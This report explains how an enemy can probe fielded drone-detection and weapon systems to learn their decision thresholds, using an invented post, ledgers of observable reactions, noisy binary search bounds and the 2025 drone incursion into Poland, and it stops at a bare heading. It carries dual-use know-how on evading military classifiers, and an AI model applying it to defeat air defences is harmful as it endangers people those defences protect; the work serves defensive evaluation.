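# How enemies probe fielded weapons and sensors to learn their decision boundaries, and what that does to reliability estimates

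## Background: decision boundaries, probes and reliability tests

Many military sensors and weapons depend on software that sorts whatever they detect into classes, such as drone or bird, and triggers an action for only some of them. Before an armed force fields such a system, testers measure how often it sorts correctly, and commanders plan around that rate. An enemy who can watch the system react can undermine those plans by varying what it sends, noting which variations set off an alarm or draw fire, and learning where the system's decisions change. It can then send mostly what the system lets pass. Researchers study the laboratory version of this as adversarial machine learning, but the same method can work against a system that doesn't learn, such as a radar that follows a fixed rule. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how long a success rate measured before the fighting will hold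 once the enemy starts to learn.

### From measurements to a decision

Take an invented system, Tollgate: a post with a few microphones and a small radar that watches a stretch of sky for drones. When its software classes an object as a drone, the post cues a gun. The barrel swings onto the object's bearing, and a gunner gets an alert and decides whether to fire. The software first reduces each object to three measurements on a scale from 0 to 10: the strength of the rotor tone, the strength of the radar echo and the steadiness of the flight path. It then combines them into a single number, the score:

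score = 0.5 × tone + 0.3 × echo + 0.2 × steadiness

Tollgate's designers set the threshold at 5, so it outputs "cue" for any score above 5 and "ignore" for the rest. An ordinary quadcopter with a tone of 8, an echo of 5 and a steadiness of 7 scores 6.9, and the gun turns toward it. A gull with no rotor tone, an echo of 5 and a steadiness of 4 scores 2.3, so Tollgate ignores it. Tollgate also ignores a quieter quadcopter with a tone of 4 and the same echo and steadiness as the first, because it scores 4.9.

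The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output changes, here from "ignore" to "cue". For Tollgate, it is every combination of measurements that scores exactly 5, which forms a flat sheet through the space of possible inputs. For a drone with an echo of 5 and a steadiness of 7, the boundary is at a tone of 4.2. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) analysed classifiers of this form, using spam filters as their example, and called the distance between an input's score and the threshold its gap. The loud quadcopter has a gap of 1.9 and the quiet one a gap of 0.1, so a slightly stronger echo would change the output for the quiet one to "cue".

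Detectors of real drones work on the same principle, but with more measurements and a less regular boundary. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, built one that cuts sound into one-second clips, summarises each clip as a list of acoustic features and uses an ensemble of decision trees to vote on whether a drone is present. The vote serves as the score, and the choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed drones. At a threshold where 1 per cent of other sounds raised an alarm, the ensemble detected 72.3 per cent of the drone clips; at a threshold where 10 per cent did, it detected 92.4 per cent. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a study of drone tracking with mobile-network base stations, makes the same trade-off explicitly. It computes two confidence scores for each object and sets each threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of real drones, so that 19 drones in 20 clear it. The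 average number of false objects per frame fell from 61.34 to 2.58.

Where birds and drones yield the same measurements, no threshold eliminates both missed drones and false alarms. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of tiny aerial targets in visible and infrared images, includes a way to measure this overlap. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and computes the Bhattacharyya distance *D* between the two, which grows as the classes separate. With equal numbers of birds and drones, the error of the best possible classifier is at most ½e^(−*D*), which is about 7 per cent when *D* is 2 and about 30 per cent when *D* is 0.5. A probing enemy hopes to find drones that sit in the overlap, because they will get past on most days.

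Tollgate's flat boundary is easier for its owners to test than most. Software that learns its rule from examples often has an irregular boundary. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) warns in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs, and that the limits of acceptable performance may occur intermittently throughout the range of inputs, far from any obvious edge. Testers know from physics that an aircraft will behave oddly near the speed of sound, but they have no theory that predicts where most learned models will do the same.

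### One cycle of probing

A probe is one presentation of an input to a fielded system whose reaction the enemy may observe. It need not be deliberate. A drone on a routine supply run past Tollgate is a probe if somebody is watching the gun. Deliberate probing runs in a loop. Suppose the enemy has lost several loud quadcopters to the post and has seen gliders of the same size pass unharmed. It infers that noise matters and that the post's behaviour changes somewhere between silence and a tone of 8. It then flies a quadcopter with a tone of 4 on the same route at the same hour, so that little else differs. Observers watch the barrel, which stays still. The enemy now believes that the change probably lies above 4, and it chooses the next flight accordingly. It can fly something a little louder to learn how much noise it can make before the post reacts, or fly the same drone again if it doubts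 what it saw.

A barrel can stay still for several reasons, so doubt about what it means is reasonable. Suppose the enemy starts with even odds between "the post ignores this drone" and "the post cues on it". Suppose also that a post that cues on the drone does so on 90 per cent of passes, with wind and background noise spoiling the rest, and that the observers notice 80 per cent of the barrel's movements. Such a post will look inert on 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28 per cent of passes. By Bayes' rule, one inert pass raises the enemy's confidence in "ignores" from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.28), or 78 per cent, and a second raises it to 93 per cent if the two passes are independent. If the observers noticed only 20 per cent of the movements, the first inert pass would raise it only to 55 per cent. A visible swing of the barrel is much stronger evidence, because Tollgate seldom cues when nothing is there.

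All of this holds only if the probe is informative, meaning that the enemy sees the reaction and can attribute it to the input it sent. If the barrel turns while two different drones are in the air, the enemy learns little because it cannot tell which one caused the reaction.

Lowd and Meek gave the loop its first formal treatment. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, and can submit any input it likes. It assigns each input a cost, because a heavily disguised sales pitch sells less. It wants to find a low-cost input that passes within a reasonable number of tries, not to map the whole boundary. An evaluator therefore should not assume that a system is safe because nobody could reconstruct its rule from outside. The enemy at Tollgate needs only one affordable drone that the post ignores, and can find it without learning that the weights are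 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### Kinds of access, in the laboratory and in the field

The speed of the loop depends on what the attacker learns from each try. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and receive outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST also divides black-box attacks by the output the attacker receives. A score-based attack uses the model's confidence, while a decision-based attack uses only the final label.

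At Tollgate, a white-box enemy would have the formula. A score-based enemy would read "4.9" after the quiet quadcopter's flight and know how narrowly it had passed. A decision-based enemy sees only whether the barrel moves. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued that decision-based attacks deserved far more attention, because real applications rarely expose their confidence scores. Their attacker can observe the decision for any input, and must already know at least one altered version of its input, however crude, that produces the decision it wants. A program then runs the Tollgate loop at machine speed, shrinking the alteration by small random steps and keeping only those that preserve the wanted decision.

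A query, the laboratory counterpart of a probe, is one input to a model and one output back. Queries are fast because the researcher gives the model exact numbers, receives every answer, and risks nothing by asking again. In the field, weather and sensor noise affect the input, the response depends on a gunner's judgement, and an observer has to see it. The enemy may also lose a drone. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) found that existing research considers attacks with unimpeded access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against deployed US Air Force systems with ordinary protections. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concluded that attacks that hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies,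 and that older techniques are often cheaper and more effective.

Camouflage and quieter motors also change a sensor's inputs, and an enemy can use repeated probing to choose among such crude measures as well as to refine subtle ones. NIST describes a civilian case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images instead of running an optimisation. Evaluators can learn from laboratory results what kinds of weakness exist, but those results are a poor guide to how many flights an enemy needs unless someone corrects for all the differences between a flight and a laboratory query.

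Papers define "black-box" attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues use the term for an attacker with no access to the target, who must build a stand-in model and hope that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the original. *BlackboxBench* (2023) uses it for both that method and direct querying, and notes a survey that reserves it for querying alone. A claim that a system resists black-box attack may therefore not apply to an enemy who flies drones past it and watches how it responds.

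### How testers arrive at a reliability figure

Engineers have traditionally measured reliability as the time between breakdowns. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook notes that this measure suits software poorly, because software does not wear out and a learned model's errors follow no standard failure rate. The relevant measure for Tollgate is its success rate, the share of drones coming within range on which the post cues the gun. Pre-contact reliability is testers' estimate of that rate before the enemy has encountered the system. Testers write down the mix of targets and conditions they expect, draw trials at random from that mix, run them independently, and divide the number of successes by the number of trials.

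Say the planners expect seven loud quadcopters in every ten drones, two fixed-wing drones and one quiet quadcopter. A test of 200 flights gives these invented results:

| Type of drone | Flights | Gun cued | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud quadcopter | 140 | 137 | 98% |
| Fixed-wing | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Quiet quadcopter | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 181 | 90.5% |

The headline figure is 90.5 per cent. Its standard error is √(0.905 × 0.095 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 86 to 95 per cent. (A test without a single failure needs a different bound.)

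The interval is valid only if the trials are independent, and Shulman's drone recordings show how easily that assumption can fail. The 1,332 drone files came from only 257 continuous recording sessions. Splitting them without regard to session puts pieces of the same session into both the training and test data, which inflates the detector's score because it recognises backgrounds from training. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the decision trees appeared to detect 93.7 per cent of drones, but the figure dropped to 87.5 per cent once Shulman kept all material from the same source on one side of the split.

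However carefully the test sample is drawn, a reliability estimate also assumes that later inputs will come from the same mix as the test inputs. Official guidance comes close to stating this assumption. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), operational tests take place in conditions as close as possible to those "expected in combat". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a test dataset that developers never see, built from pre-existing scenarios such as defence planning scenarios. The manual hedges the assumption by also requiring the dataset to contain examples unlike the training data, and test plans to name the measures that will need fresh evaluation as the threat changes. These rules may change soon, because as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-test policies by the end of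 the year, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

If the enemy discovers that quiet quadcopters tend to get through, and changes its purchases until they make up eight drones in ten, with one loud quadcopter and one fixed-wing drone for the remainder, the expected success rate becomes 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 98 + 0.1 × 90, or about 51 per cent. Tollgate and the rates in the table have not changed, but the result is far outside the interval of 86 to 95, because that interval allows only for luck in drawing the sample. The new figure is also much less certain, because it depends mostly on the rate for quiet quadcopters. Random sampling gave that type the fewest flights, only 20, and 8 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent.

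Mixes also change without an enemy's help. The National Academies mention altered landscapes and dirt on sensors, which tend to degrade performance slowly. An enemy who learns deliberately pushes the mix towards the worst row, and how far it can push depends on how the failures are distributed. If Tollgate's 19 misses came from gusts of wind that affected every type equally, the enemy would have no pattern to exploit. But if 11 of its 12 missed quiet drones shared one combination of tone and echo, that would be an exploitable failure region, meaning a set of inputs on which the system fails repeatably, so that whoever finds it can use it again. Tollgate's overall rate would be 90.5 per cent in either case. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Defense guidebook calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately. It also cautions that standard test designs, which assume smooth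 behaviour between the points they sample, tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

### Probing, theft and swamping

A falling success rate does not prove that the enemy has been probing, because a captured post, a stolen parameter file or leaked training data can also reveal weaknesses. The National Academies warn that exposure of training and test data is enough to give an adversary a tool for finding inputs that fail in the field. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such material helps an attacker in a small experiment with a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the architecture, working from a substitute model, cut it to 18 per cent. Full knowledge therefore lowered accuracy by only ten more percentage points,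 though the test used small images delivered digitally, and they caution that results will vary from case to case. They also considered training several models on separate slices of the data and swapping in a fresh one after a leak, which makes sense only as a remedy for theft. Unless data are unlimited, this generally does more harm than good, because each slice yields a weaker model.

Swamping involves no learning. If Tollgate's gun can stop six drones a minute and twelve arrive in that minute, six get through even if the classifier sorted all twelve correctly. Decoys work on people in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe an enemy who generates false detections until the analysts checking them run out of time or start ignoring the system. NIST classes these as availability attacks, separate from integrity attacks, which make a model give wrong answers, and privacy attacks, which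 extract information about the model or its data.

Swamping, stolen knowledge and probing call for different remedies, so evaluators need to tell them apart, and combat records can help. Under swamping, the defence's success rate falls as more drones arrive at once and recovers when they come singly. Stolen knowledge tends to show as a sudden drop in success, perhaps at first contact, with no series of odd flights before it. If the enemy is probing, its attacks should vary in small ways at first and then increasingly repeat whatever got through. Real campaigns will blur these patterns, because even a mass raid meant only to swamp the defence lets enemy observers watch dozens of its reactions.

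## Estimating how much an enemy can observe

Only informative probes teach an enemy anything, so a count of the drones that fly past a system overstates what the enemy learns, usually by a wide margin. An evaluator can estimate the smaller number with a short product, the ledger of informative probes:

informative probes = encounters × share observed × share attributable to this system

An encounter occurs when one object comes close enough to one post for the software to react. The share observed is the fraction of encounters in which the enemy learns what the post did, even if it did nothing. The share attributable is the fraction of observed encounters in which the enemy can trace the outcome to this system and this input.

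### Counting encounters

Drone traffic in the war in Ukraine gives an idea of realistic numbers. Russia fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine between January and early September 2025, or about 140 a day, according to an Associated Press count in Newsday (2025). Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) gives a figure of 6,421 Russian drones for November 2026, or about 214 a day, with 96 to 707 launched at a time. Figures for Ukrainian drones over Russia are higher but less trustworthy. In *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), Kommersant calculated from Russian defence ministry reports that air defences shot down 118 a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day by November. The ministry publishes only its claimed successes, and Owl Insight judges the data almost certainly manipulated, because people keep posting footage of drones hitting their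 targets.

These figures cover long-range attacks. Short-range drones are far more numerous near the front. *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps* (Dyner, 2025) reports that Russia used around 3,500 drones of all kinds a day there, including reconnaissance and supply drones.

A single system meets only a small part of a national total. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Rannou, 2026) reports an analysis that found more than 630 Russian drones over the city between 1 August and 20 October 2026, or about eight a day. But an evaluator should pool encounters across every post that runs the same software with the same threshold, because those posts share a decision boundary and the enemy can use what it learns at one post against the others. If an army fields 40 Tollgate posts for 180 days and each meets a drone every three or four days, the enemy accumulates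 about 2,000 encounters.

About 44 per cent of the drones in Owl Insight's November count were jet-powered. An enemy learns little about how a post treats propeller drones by flying jets past it, so the evaluator should count each type separately.

Tollgate's own records are a poor source for these counts. They include the drones it cued on but may omit the ones it didn't, which are the encounters an enemy most wants to find. Analysts have to look for those in data from other sensors, wreckage and damage reports.

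### Reaction channels

The enemy can learn of a reaction in several ways, which differ in speed and in who has access to them.

| Channel | What it reveals | How late | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The sensor found the object and somebody fired | Seconds | Observers nearby, or the drone's own camera |
| Tracking emissions | A radar has singled out an object | Seconds | Units with suitable receivers in range |
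| Alerts and scrambles | A commander took the threat seriously | Minutes to hours | Often the general public |
| Radio traffic | A post or headquarters has become busy; more if the enemy can read the messages | Seconds, or much longer if messages need decoding | Signals units |
| Published footage and statements | The outcome and place, sometimes the weapon | Hours to months | Everyone |
| Silence | No visible reaction, for an unknown reason | Once the drone has passed | Only those who would have seen a reaction |

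For each channel, the evaluator should count the other decisions that come between the software's output and what the enemy sees. An observer with a clear view of Tollgate's barrel sees the software's decision almost directly, but a shot also depends on the gunner. A fighter scramble depends on a regional commander who may be responding to a dozen reports at once, so the enemy learns very little from it about any one sensor.

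Some channels reveal nothing about a particular system's decisions. Tollgate's radar sweeps the sky in the same way whether or not a drone is present, so an enemy can use its emissions to locate it but not to learn what it decides. A radar that concentrates on objects of interest reveals more, and an enemy who listens for long enough may infer which objects it prioritizes.

The lack of a reaction is the easiest channel to miscount. It counts toward the share observed only if the enemy knows that the post was switched on and in range, and had someone or something in place that would have noticed a reaction.

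### What spoils the signal

Even a well-placed enemy often cannot tell what the software decided. Suppose, as before, that a post whose software recognises a drone turns its gun on 90 per cent of passes. The gunner then fires on 60 per cent of those occasions, and one engagement in three brings the drone down. An enemy starts with even odds that the software recognises its drone. If it can reliably see whether the gun turns, it can be 91 per cent confident after one pass without movement that the software does not recognise the drone. If it can see only gunfire, a pass without any takes it to 68 per cent, because the gunner may have chosen not to fire. If it learns only that the drone survived, it reaches 55 per cent, because the gunner may also have fired and missed.

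Overlapping defences make it harder for an enemy to tell which one worked. When a drone falls over a town with three kinds of air defence, its owner may not know which one fired, or whether jamming brought it down. Defences also react when no one is probing them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that on 13 September 2025, Polish jets scrambled and Lublin airport closed during an alert of about two hours over radar returns that the military later said the weather may have caused. An enemy with a drone nearby that evening could have wrongly concluded that the drone had triggered the alert.

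Destroyed probes cause a different problem, because they are less likely to report what happened than probes that survive. Suppose the enemy flies 100 drones of one type past Tollgate posts and relies on their radio links to learn the outcomes. The guns shoot down 30, of which 10 transmit some sign of the engagement first. Another 10 go silent because of jamming or mechanical faults, and 60 report an uneventful flight. If the enemy counts only the 70 that reported, it concludes that the posts shoot down 14 per cent of the drones, when the true figure is 30 per cent. If it assumes that every drone that went silent was shot down, it concludes that the figure is 40 per cent.

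Disappearances of this kind are common. Euronews (2024) reported on more than four dozen Russian drones that went missing after one attack. The analyst John Hardie told Euronews that Ukraine feeds such drones false satellite-navigation positions, a method called spoofing, so that they veer off course without detecting the interference. Russian planners would then have had to infer from external evidence which drones had got lost and which had been shot down.

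An enemy can still learn from a noisy probe but must repeat it, so the evaluator should record each channel's reliability alongside the number of probes it supplies.

### Filling in the ledger

This ledger for the invented 180-day campaign separates posts in towns, where many people watch and several systems overlap, from posts in open country.

| Location | Encounters | Share observed | Share attributable | Informative probes |
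|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 1,200 | 60% | 20% | 144 |
| Open country | 800 | 10% | 70% | 56 |
| All | 2,000 | 40% | 25% | 200 |

The 60 per cent for towns combines three channels. The enemy can see the reaction through the drone's video link in 40 per cent of encounters, through agents on the ground in 25 per cent, and in published footage in 11 per cent. Some encounters are visible through more than one channel, so the combined figure is lower than the sum of 76 per cent. If the channels are independent, the reaction is visible through at least one of them in 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.89, or 60 per cent, of encounters. But good weather improves all three at once, which increases the overlap and brings the total slightly below 60 per cent.

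Splitting the ledger by location also guards against a mistake in the second share. Across all 2,000 encounters, the circumstances would allow attribution in 40 per cent (20 per cent of those in towns and 70 per cent of the rest). Multiplying 2,000 by 40 per cent and again by 40 per cent gives 320 informative probes, which is 60 per cent too many because the enemy sees a larger share of the encounters in towns, where attribution is less often possible.

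The shares are hard to guess, but evaluators can measure them roughly. They can draw 100 past encounters at random and give a team of their own analysts only what an outsider could have had: public posts, flight-tracking data, the view from nearby roads, and recordings from a receiver outside the perimeter. The analysts then state what the system did in each encounter and how they know, and the evaluators check the answers against the records. If the team correctly traces 10 of the 100 to Tollgate, the best estimate is 200 informative probes in 2,000 encounters, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 110 to 350. The enemy may have agents or decoded messages that the team lacks, so a cautious planner would use the upper end of that interval.

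### Delay and cost

Two hundred informative probes spread over 180 days come to about 1.1 a day, but the enemy needs time to collect the observations, interpret them and change what it sends. If that takes 15 days, the drones it flies on day 60 reflect only what it saw by day 45, from about 50 probes. An evaluator who needs a reliability figure for a given date should count probes only up to that date minus the delay.

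The delay also limits how often the enemy can adjust its probing. The campaign allows twelve rounds of about 17 informative probes each with a 15-day cycle, or four rounds of 50 with a 45-day cycle. The total is the same, but the enemy has to choose all the probes in a round before it sees any of their results. Slow channels lengthen the cycle, so footage that appears a month after a flight may matter less than a glimpse of the barrel that reaches the enemy's drone unit the same evening.

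Cost matters mainly for deliberate probes, because an enemy that launches drones to attack something spends the money anyway and gets the information free. *Russia Tests NATO With Poland Drone Breach* (Fix and Dumbacher, 2025) puts the production cost of the type of drone that entered Poland at about $35,000. *What Moscow learned from its drone breach of Poland* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2025) gives roughly €20,000, and *Testing the Threshold* (van den Berg and Stijnman, 2025) gives a range of $10,000 to $70,000. In the open-country row of the ledger, 7 per cent of encounters are informative, so the enemy flies about 14 drones for each informative probe, which would cost about $500,000 at $35,000 apiece.

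An enemy that sets out to probe would improve those odds by picking an isolated post and arranging for someone to watch. If that raised the share observed to 80 per cent and left the share attributable at 70 per cent, each informative probe would take fewer than two flights on average and cost about $62,500. Thirty flights would add about 17 informative probes for about a million dollars. Deliberate probing therefore needs its own row in the ledger, because averages from ordinary traffic badly understate its yield.

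### The drones over Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with 415 drones, and some of them flew into Poland. Many officials and analysts called the incursion a probe of NATO's air defences. It is a useful test of the ledger because so much of the reaction became public.

The number of encounters was uncertain for a year. A NATO source first reported six to ten drones, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online's *NATO does not treat drone incident as a Russian attack, source says*. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, reported 19 airspace violations between 23:30 and 06:30, and Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025) later quoted a Polish general, Maciej Klisz, who put the number at 23. Military prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026 with a count of more than 30 drones at 27 places, according to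 Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). They were Gerberas, cheap drones that Russia uses mostly as decoys. They took off from mobile launchers in western Russia and occupied territory, and several crossed Belarus. One came down 300 kilometres inside Poland. Rzeczpospolita found most were unarmed, whereas Klisz had said even the decoys carried explosives.

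Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, and fighters shot down three or four drones. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025) adds that German Patriot missile batteries went on high alert and that an Italian early-warning aircraft and an allied tanker supported the jets. Poland also sent helicopters and a Saab 340 radar aircraft, and four airports closed.

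Much of this was visible to anyone with an internet connection. Flight-tracking sites showed the Saab in the air for about nine hours (The Aviationist, 2025), and Tusk told parliament how many fighters and which types of helicopter had flown. Airport closure notices gave their expiry times. Russian news agencies repeated the closures and the emergency cabinet meeting to their own audience, according to OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter*. Better-equipped observers could have learned more. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security officer, thought the flight may have let Russia follow the sequence of Poland's radar responses (Tenisheva, *Experts*, 2025).

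Public information was much worse at showing which system had done what. TWZ's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (2025) could not establish which aircraft had shot down which drone. It reproduced a post saying that NATO forces had shot down a Gerbera found at Czosnówka, but an analyst quoted by The Aviationist thought the drone there had clearly run out of fuel. Early posts blamed a drone for wrecking a house in Wyryki. Suspicion then moved to a missile from a Polish F-16, and Rzeczpospolita now attributes the damage to a missile from a Dutch F-35. The prosecutors also found that missiles had missed their targets and landed in a field and a wood. To somebody tracking only the drones, a drone that a missile had missed would have looked like one that nobody had fired at.

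An outside observer also could not tell why the Patriots did not fire. The batteries might have failed to detect the drones, or they might have had orders not to use expensive missiles on them. A NATO source then told Reuters that the radars had detected the drones but the batteries had not engaged them. Russia probably learned more about the Patriots from that remark than from the flight itself.

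Whether Russia meant to send the drones into Poland is still disputed. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, argued that one or two might stray but that 19 doing so by accident "defies imagination". Some of the hardware also suggests intent. Van den Berg and Stijnman note that many of the drones carried extra fuel tanks instead of explosives, and Militarnyi's *Iranian Jamming-Resistant GNSS Antennas Found on Russian Drones that Flew into Poland* describes antennas that only several coordinated transmitters can fool. Some drones also contained Polish SIM cards. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare specialist, told the Associated Press that drones navigating without satellite signals could have got so deep into Poland only if Russia had given them a target there.

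The number of drones is weaker evidence than Sikorski suggests, because drones in one raid do not go astray independently. Officials and analysts told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that Russia often programs drones in bulk, so 19 or 20 that meet the same interference may respond identically. Russian drones had also strayed into Belarus, with at least 26 entering in the early hours of 30 July 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *July records 96 Russian drones flying from Ukraine into Belarus, Belsat says*. RFE/RL's *Look Who's Shooting Down Russian Drones* estimates at least 700 such entries since July 2024. Belarus telephoned Poland to warn it on the night drones entered Poland. The Spectator's *Why is Putin probing Poland with drones?* (2025) objects that scattered, slow drones make an odd test of air defences, but Russia mostly sends slow drones, so it would benefit from knowing how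 NATO handles them.

The fuel tanks would also suit a decoy bound for Lviv, near the Polish border. The SIM cards are weak evidence, since Kyiv Post reports that Russian drones have carried foreign ones since 2023, when analysts thought they helped with steering. One senior Western intelligence official told CNN they leaned towards an accident. Polish investigators, with another year of evidence, reportedly lean towards a deliberate test of Poland's procedures, also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. Their view makes a deliberate act somewhat more likely than it looked in 2025, but the file on motive is secret, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

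A probe need not be deliberate, so intent affects the ledger mainly by changing the share of reactions the enemy can attribute. Planners who chose the routes could match each reaction to a drone's position, but if the drones had been led astray, their planners might not know where the drones were unless the modems sent back their positions. Either way, the enemy gained few informative probes. The 30 or so drones set off what was largely one combined response, so for an enemy studying how NATO scrambles its fighters, the night counts as one informative probe, or a few if the response changed over the seven hours. The count is even lower for any single weapon, because the enemy would have to know who fired.

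Reaction times from 10 September may also have gone out of date quickly, because two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a new air-defence mission on its eastern flank (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) reports that experts expect a series of small incursions. Russia could learn more from the same number of drones that way, because each drone would arrive alone and draw its own reaction.

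## Counting the probes needed to find one threshold or choose among tactics

The 200 informative probes in the ledger could be plenty or far too few, depending on what the enemy wants to learn. The kinds of learning that take the fewest probes need no model of the classifier. An enemy can look for the speed at which a post starts to react, or it can try several tactics and keep whichever gets through most often. The same two problems arise in sending messages over noisy lines and in comparing drugs, and formulas from those fields give an evaluator a first estimate of how many probes each takes.

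### Finding one threshold

Many radars discard slow objects, because most of them are birds or weather. In April 2015 a small manned gyrocopter flew from Gettysburg to the grounds of the US Capitol. Gortney (2015), then commander of the US-Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, testified that several sensors had detected it on the way, but that its flight parameters fell below the threshold for telling aircraft from birds, terrain and weather.

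Suppose Tollgate's owners add such a filter. They choose a minimum speed, a whole number from 1 to 128 km/h, and anything slower never reaches the scoring software. An enemy that doesn't know the setting flies a loud quadcopter past at 64 km/h. If Tollgate reacts, the minimum is 64 or lower; if it doesn't, the minimum is 65 or higher. Either result leaves 64 possible settings, and the next flight, at 32 or 96, halves them again. After seven flights only one remains, because 2⁷ = 128. This is binary search, and doubling the number of possible settings would add only one flight.

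An enemy needs few probes because it can choose each speed based on the last reply. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares a learner who does this with one who only watches inputs as they arrive. To locate a threshold within a fraction ε of its range, the learner who chooses inputs needs about log₂(1/ε) replies, while the one who watches needs a number proportional to 1/ε, because few arbitrary inputs land near the threshold. For one part in 128, that means 7 replies against something on the order of 128. An enemy therefore learns much less per drone from watching routine traffic past Tollgate than from a few planned flights.

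### Allowing for misread reactions

Seven flights are enough only if the enemy reads every reaction correctly. If it misreads one in five, it has a 21 per cent chance (0.8⁷) of getting all seven right, and a single mistake can make it discard the half of the range that contains the threshold.

Information theory puts a floor under the number of probes it needs instead. A reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit. When the enemy misreads a share *p* of reactions, each answer leaves some doubt about what really happened. The binary entropy measures that doubt:

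H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a probe's yes-or-no result is wrong with probability *p*, the probe can give the enemy at most 1 − H(*p*) bits, where H is the binary entropy. At *p* = 0.2 the entropy is 0.722 bits, which leaves 0.278. Picking one setting out of 128 takes 7 bits, so the enemy needs at least 7/0.278, or about 25, probes.

The enemy can remedy this by repeating each flight and trusting the majority result. To be right about the filter 95 per cent of the time, it would have to fly at each of the seven speeds 13 times, or 91 flights in all. It would need only about 46 flights on average if it repeated each speed until one result led the other by four.

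Probabilistic bisection usually improves on both. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits the idea to Horstein, who wanted to send a number over a noisy channel. The searcher changes the candidates' weights but never discards a candidate. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber describe the method in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (2016). The searcher probes at the median of its current beliefs, multiplies the weight on the side the reply favours by 2(1 − *p*) and the weight on the other side by 2*p*, and repeats.

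At Tollgate, the first flight is again at 64 km/h. If the post seems to react, the weight on settings up to 64 rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the second flight is at the new median, 40. The third is at 25 if the post seems to react again and at 55 if it doesn't. If the first reply was wrong, later replies will gradually push the median back above 64.

How many extra probes this takes depends on how sure the enemy wants to be. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that for *n* settings and a tolerated chance δ of a wrong answer, the best average approaches

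(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)]

as *n* grows. The first term is the floor, less a discount for the searches that the enemy can allow to fail. The second roughly covers checking the answer against its neighbours on either side. For 128 settings, *p* = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the sum is about 31. Since 128 is a small number for a formula of this type, an evaluator should also look at an older bound by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which Gu and Xu quote. It guarantees that 48 probes are enough on average.

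| Reactions misread | Most bits per probe | Floor | Average at 95% confidence (Gu and Xu) | Average at 95% confidence (older guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 | 16 | 27 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 25 | 31 | 48 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 59 | 74 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 241 | 303 | 410 |

A cautious planner should assume the smaller averages and not rely on the enemy lacking mathematical expertise. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, found that plain repetition used 2.3 times as many samples as their refined search, but that was with a billion settings. In the same experiments, two earlier algorithms did worse than repetition despite having better theoretical guarantees.

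The table also treats missed reactions and false ones as equally likely. Tollgate's observers make mostly the first kind of error. A post that cues on a drone looks inert on 28 per cent of passes, while false swings of the barrel are rare. If false swings never happened, a probe could carry up to 0.53 bits and the floor would be 13 probes. Averaging the two error rates to 14 per cent and using the symmetric formula would put the floor at 17, making the post seem harder to probe than it is.

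Prior intelligence reduces the number of probes further. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved bounds that use the entropy of the searcher's initial beliefs instead of log₂ *n*. If an enemy already knows that the minimum lies between 41 and 56 km/h, it has 16 equally likely candidates, or 4 bits to find, and the lower bound at *p* = 0.2 drops from 25 probes to 14.

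### Where the threshold search breaks down

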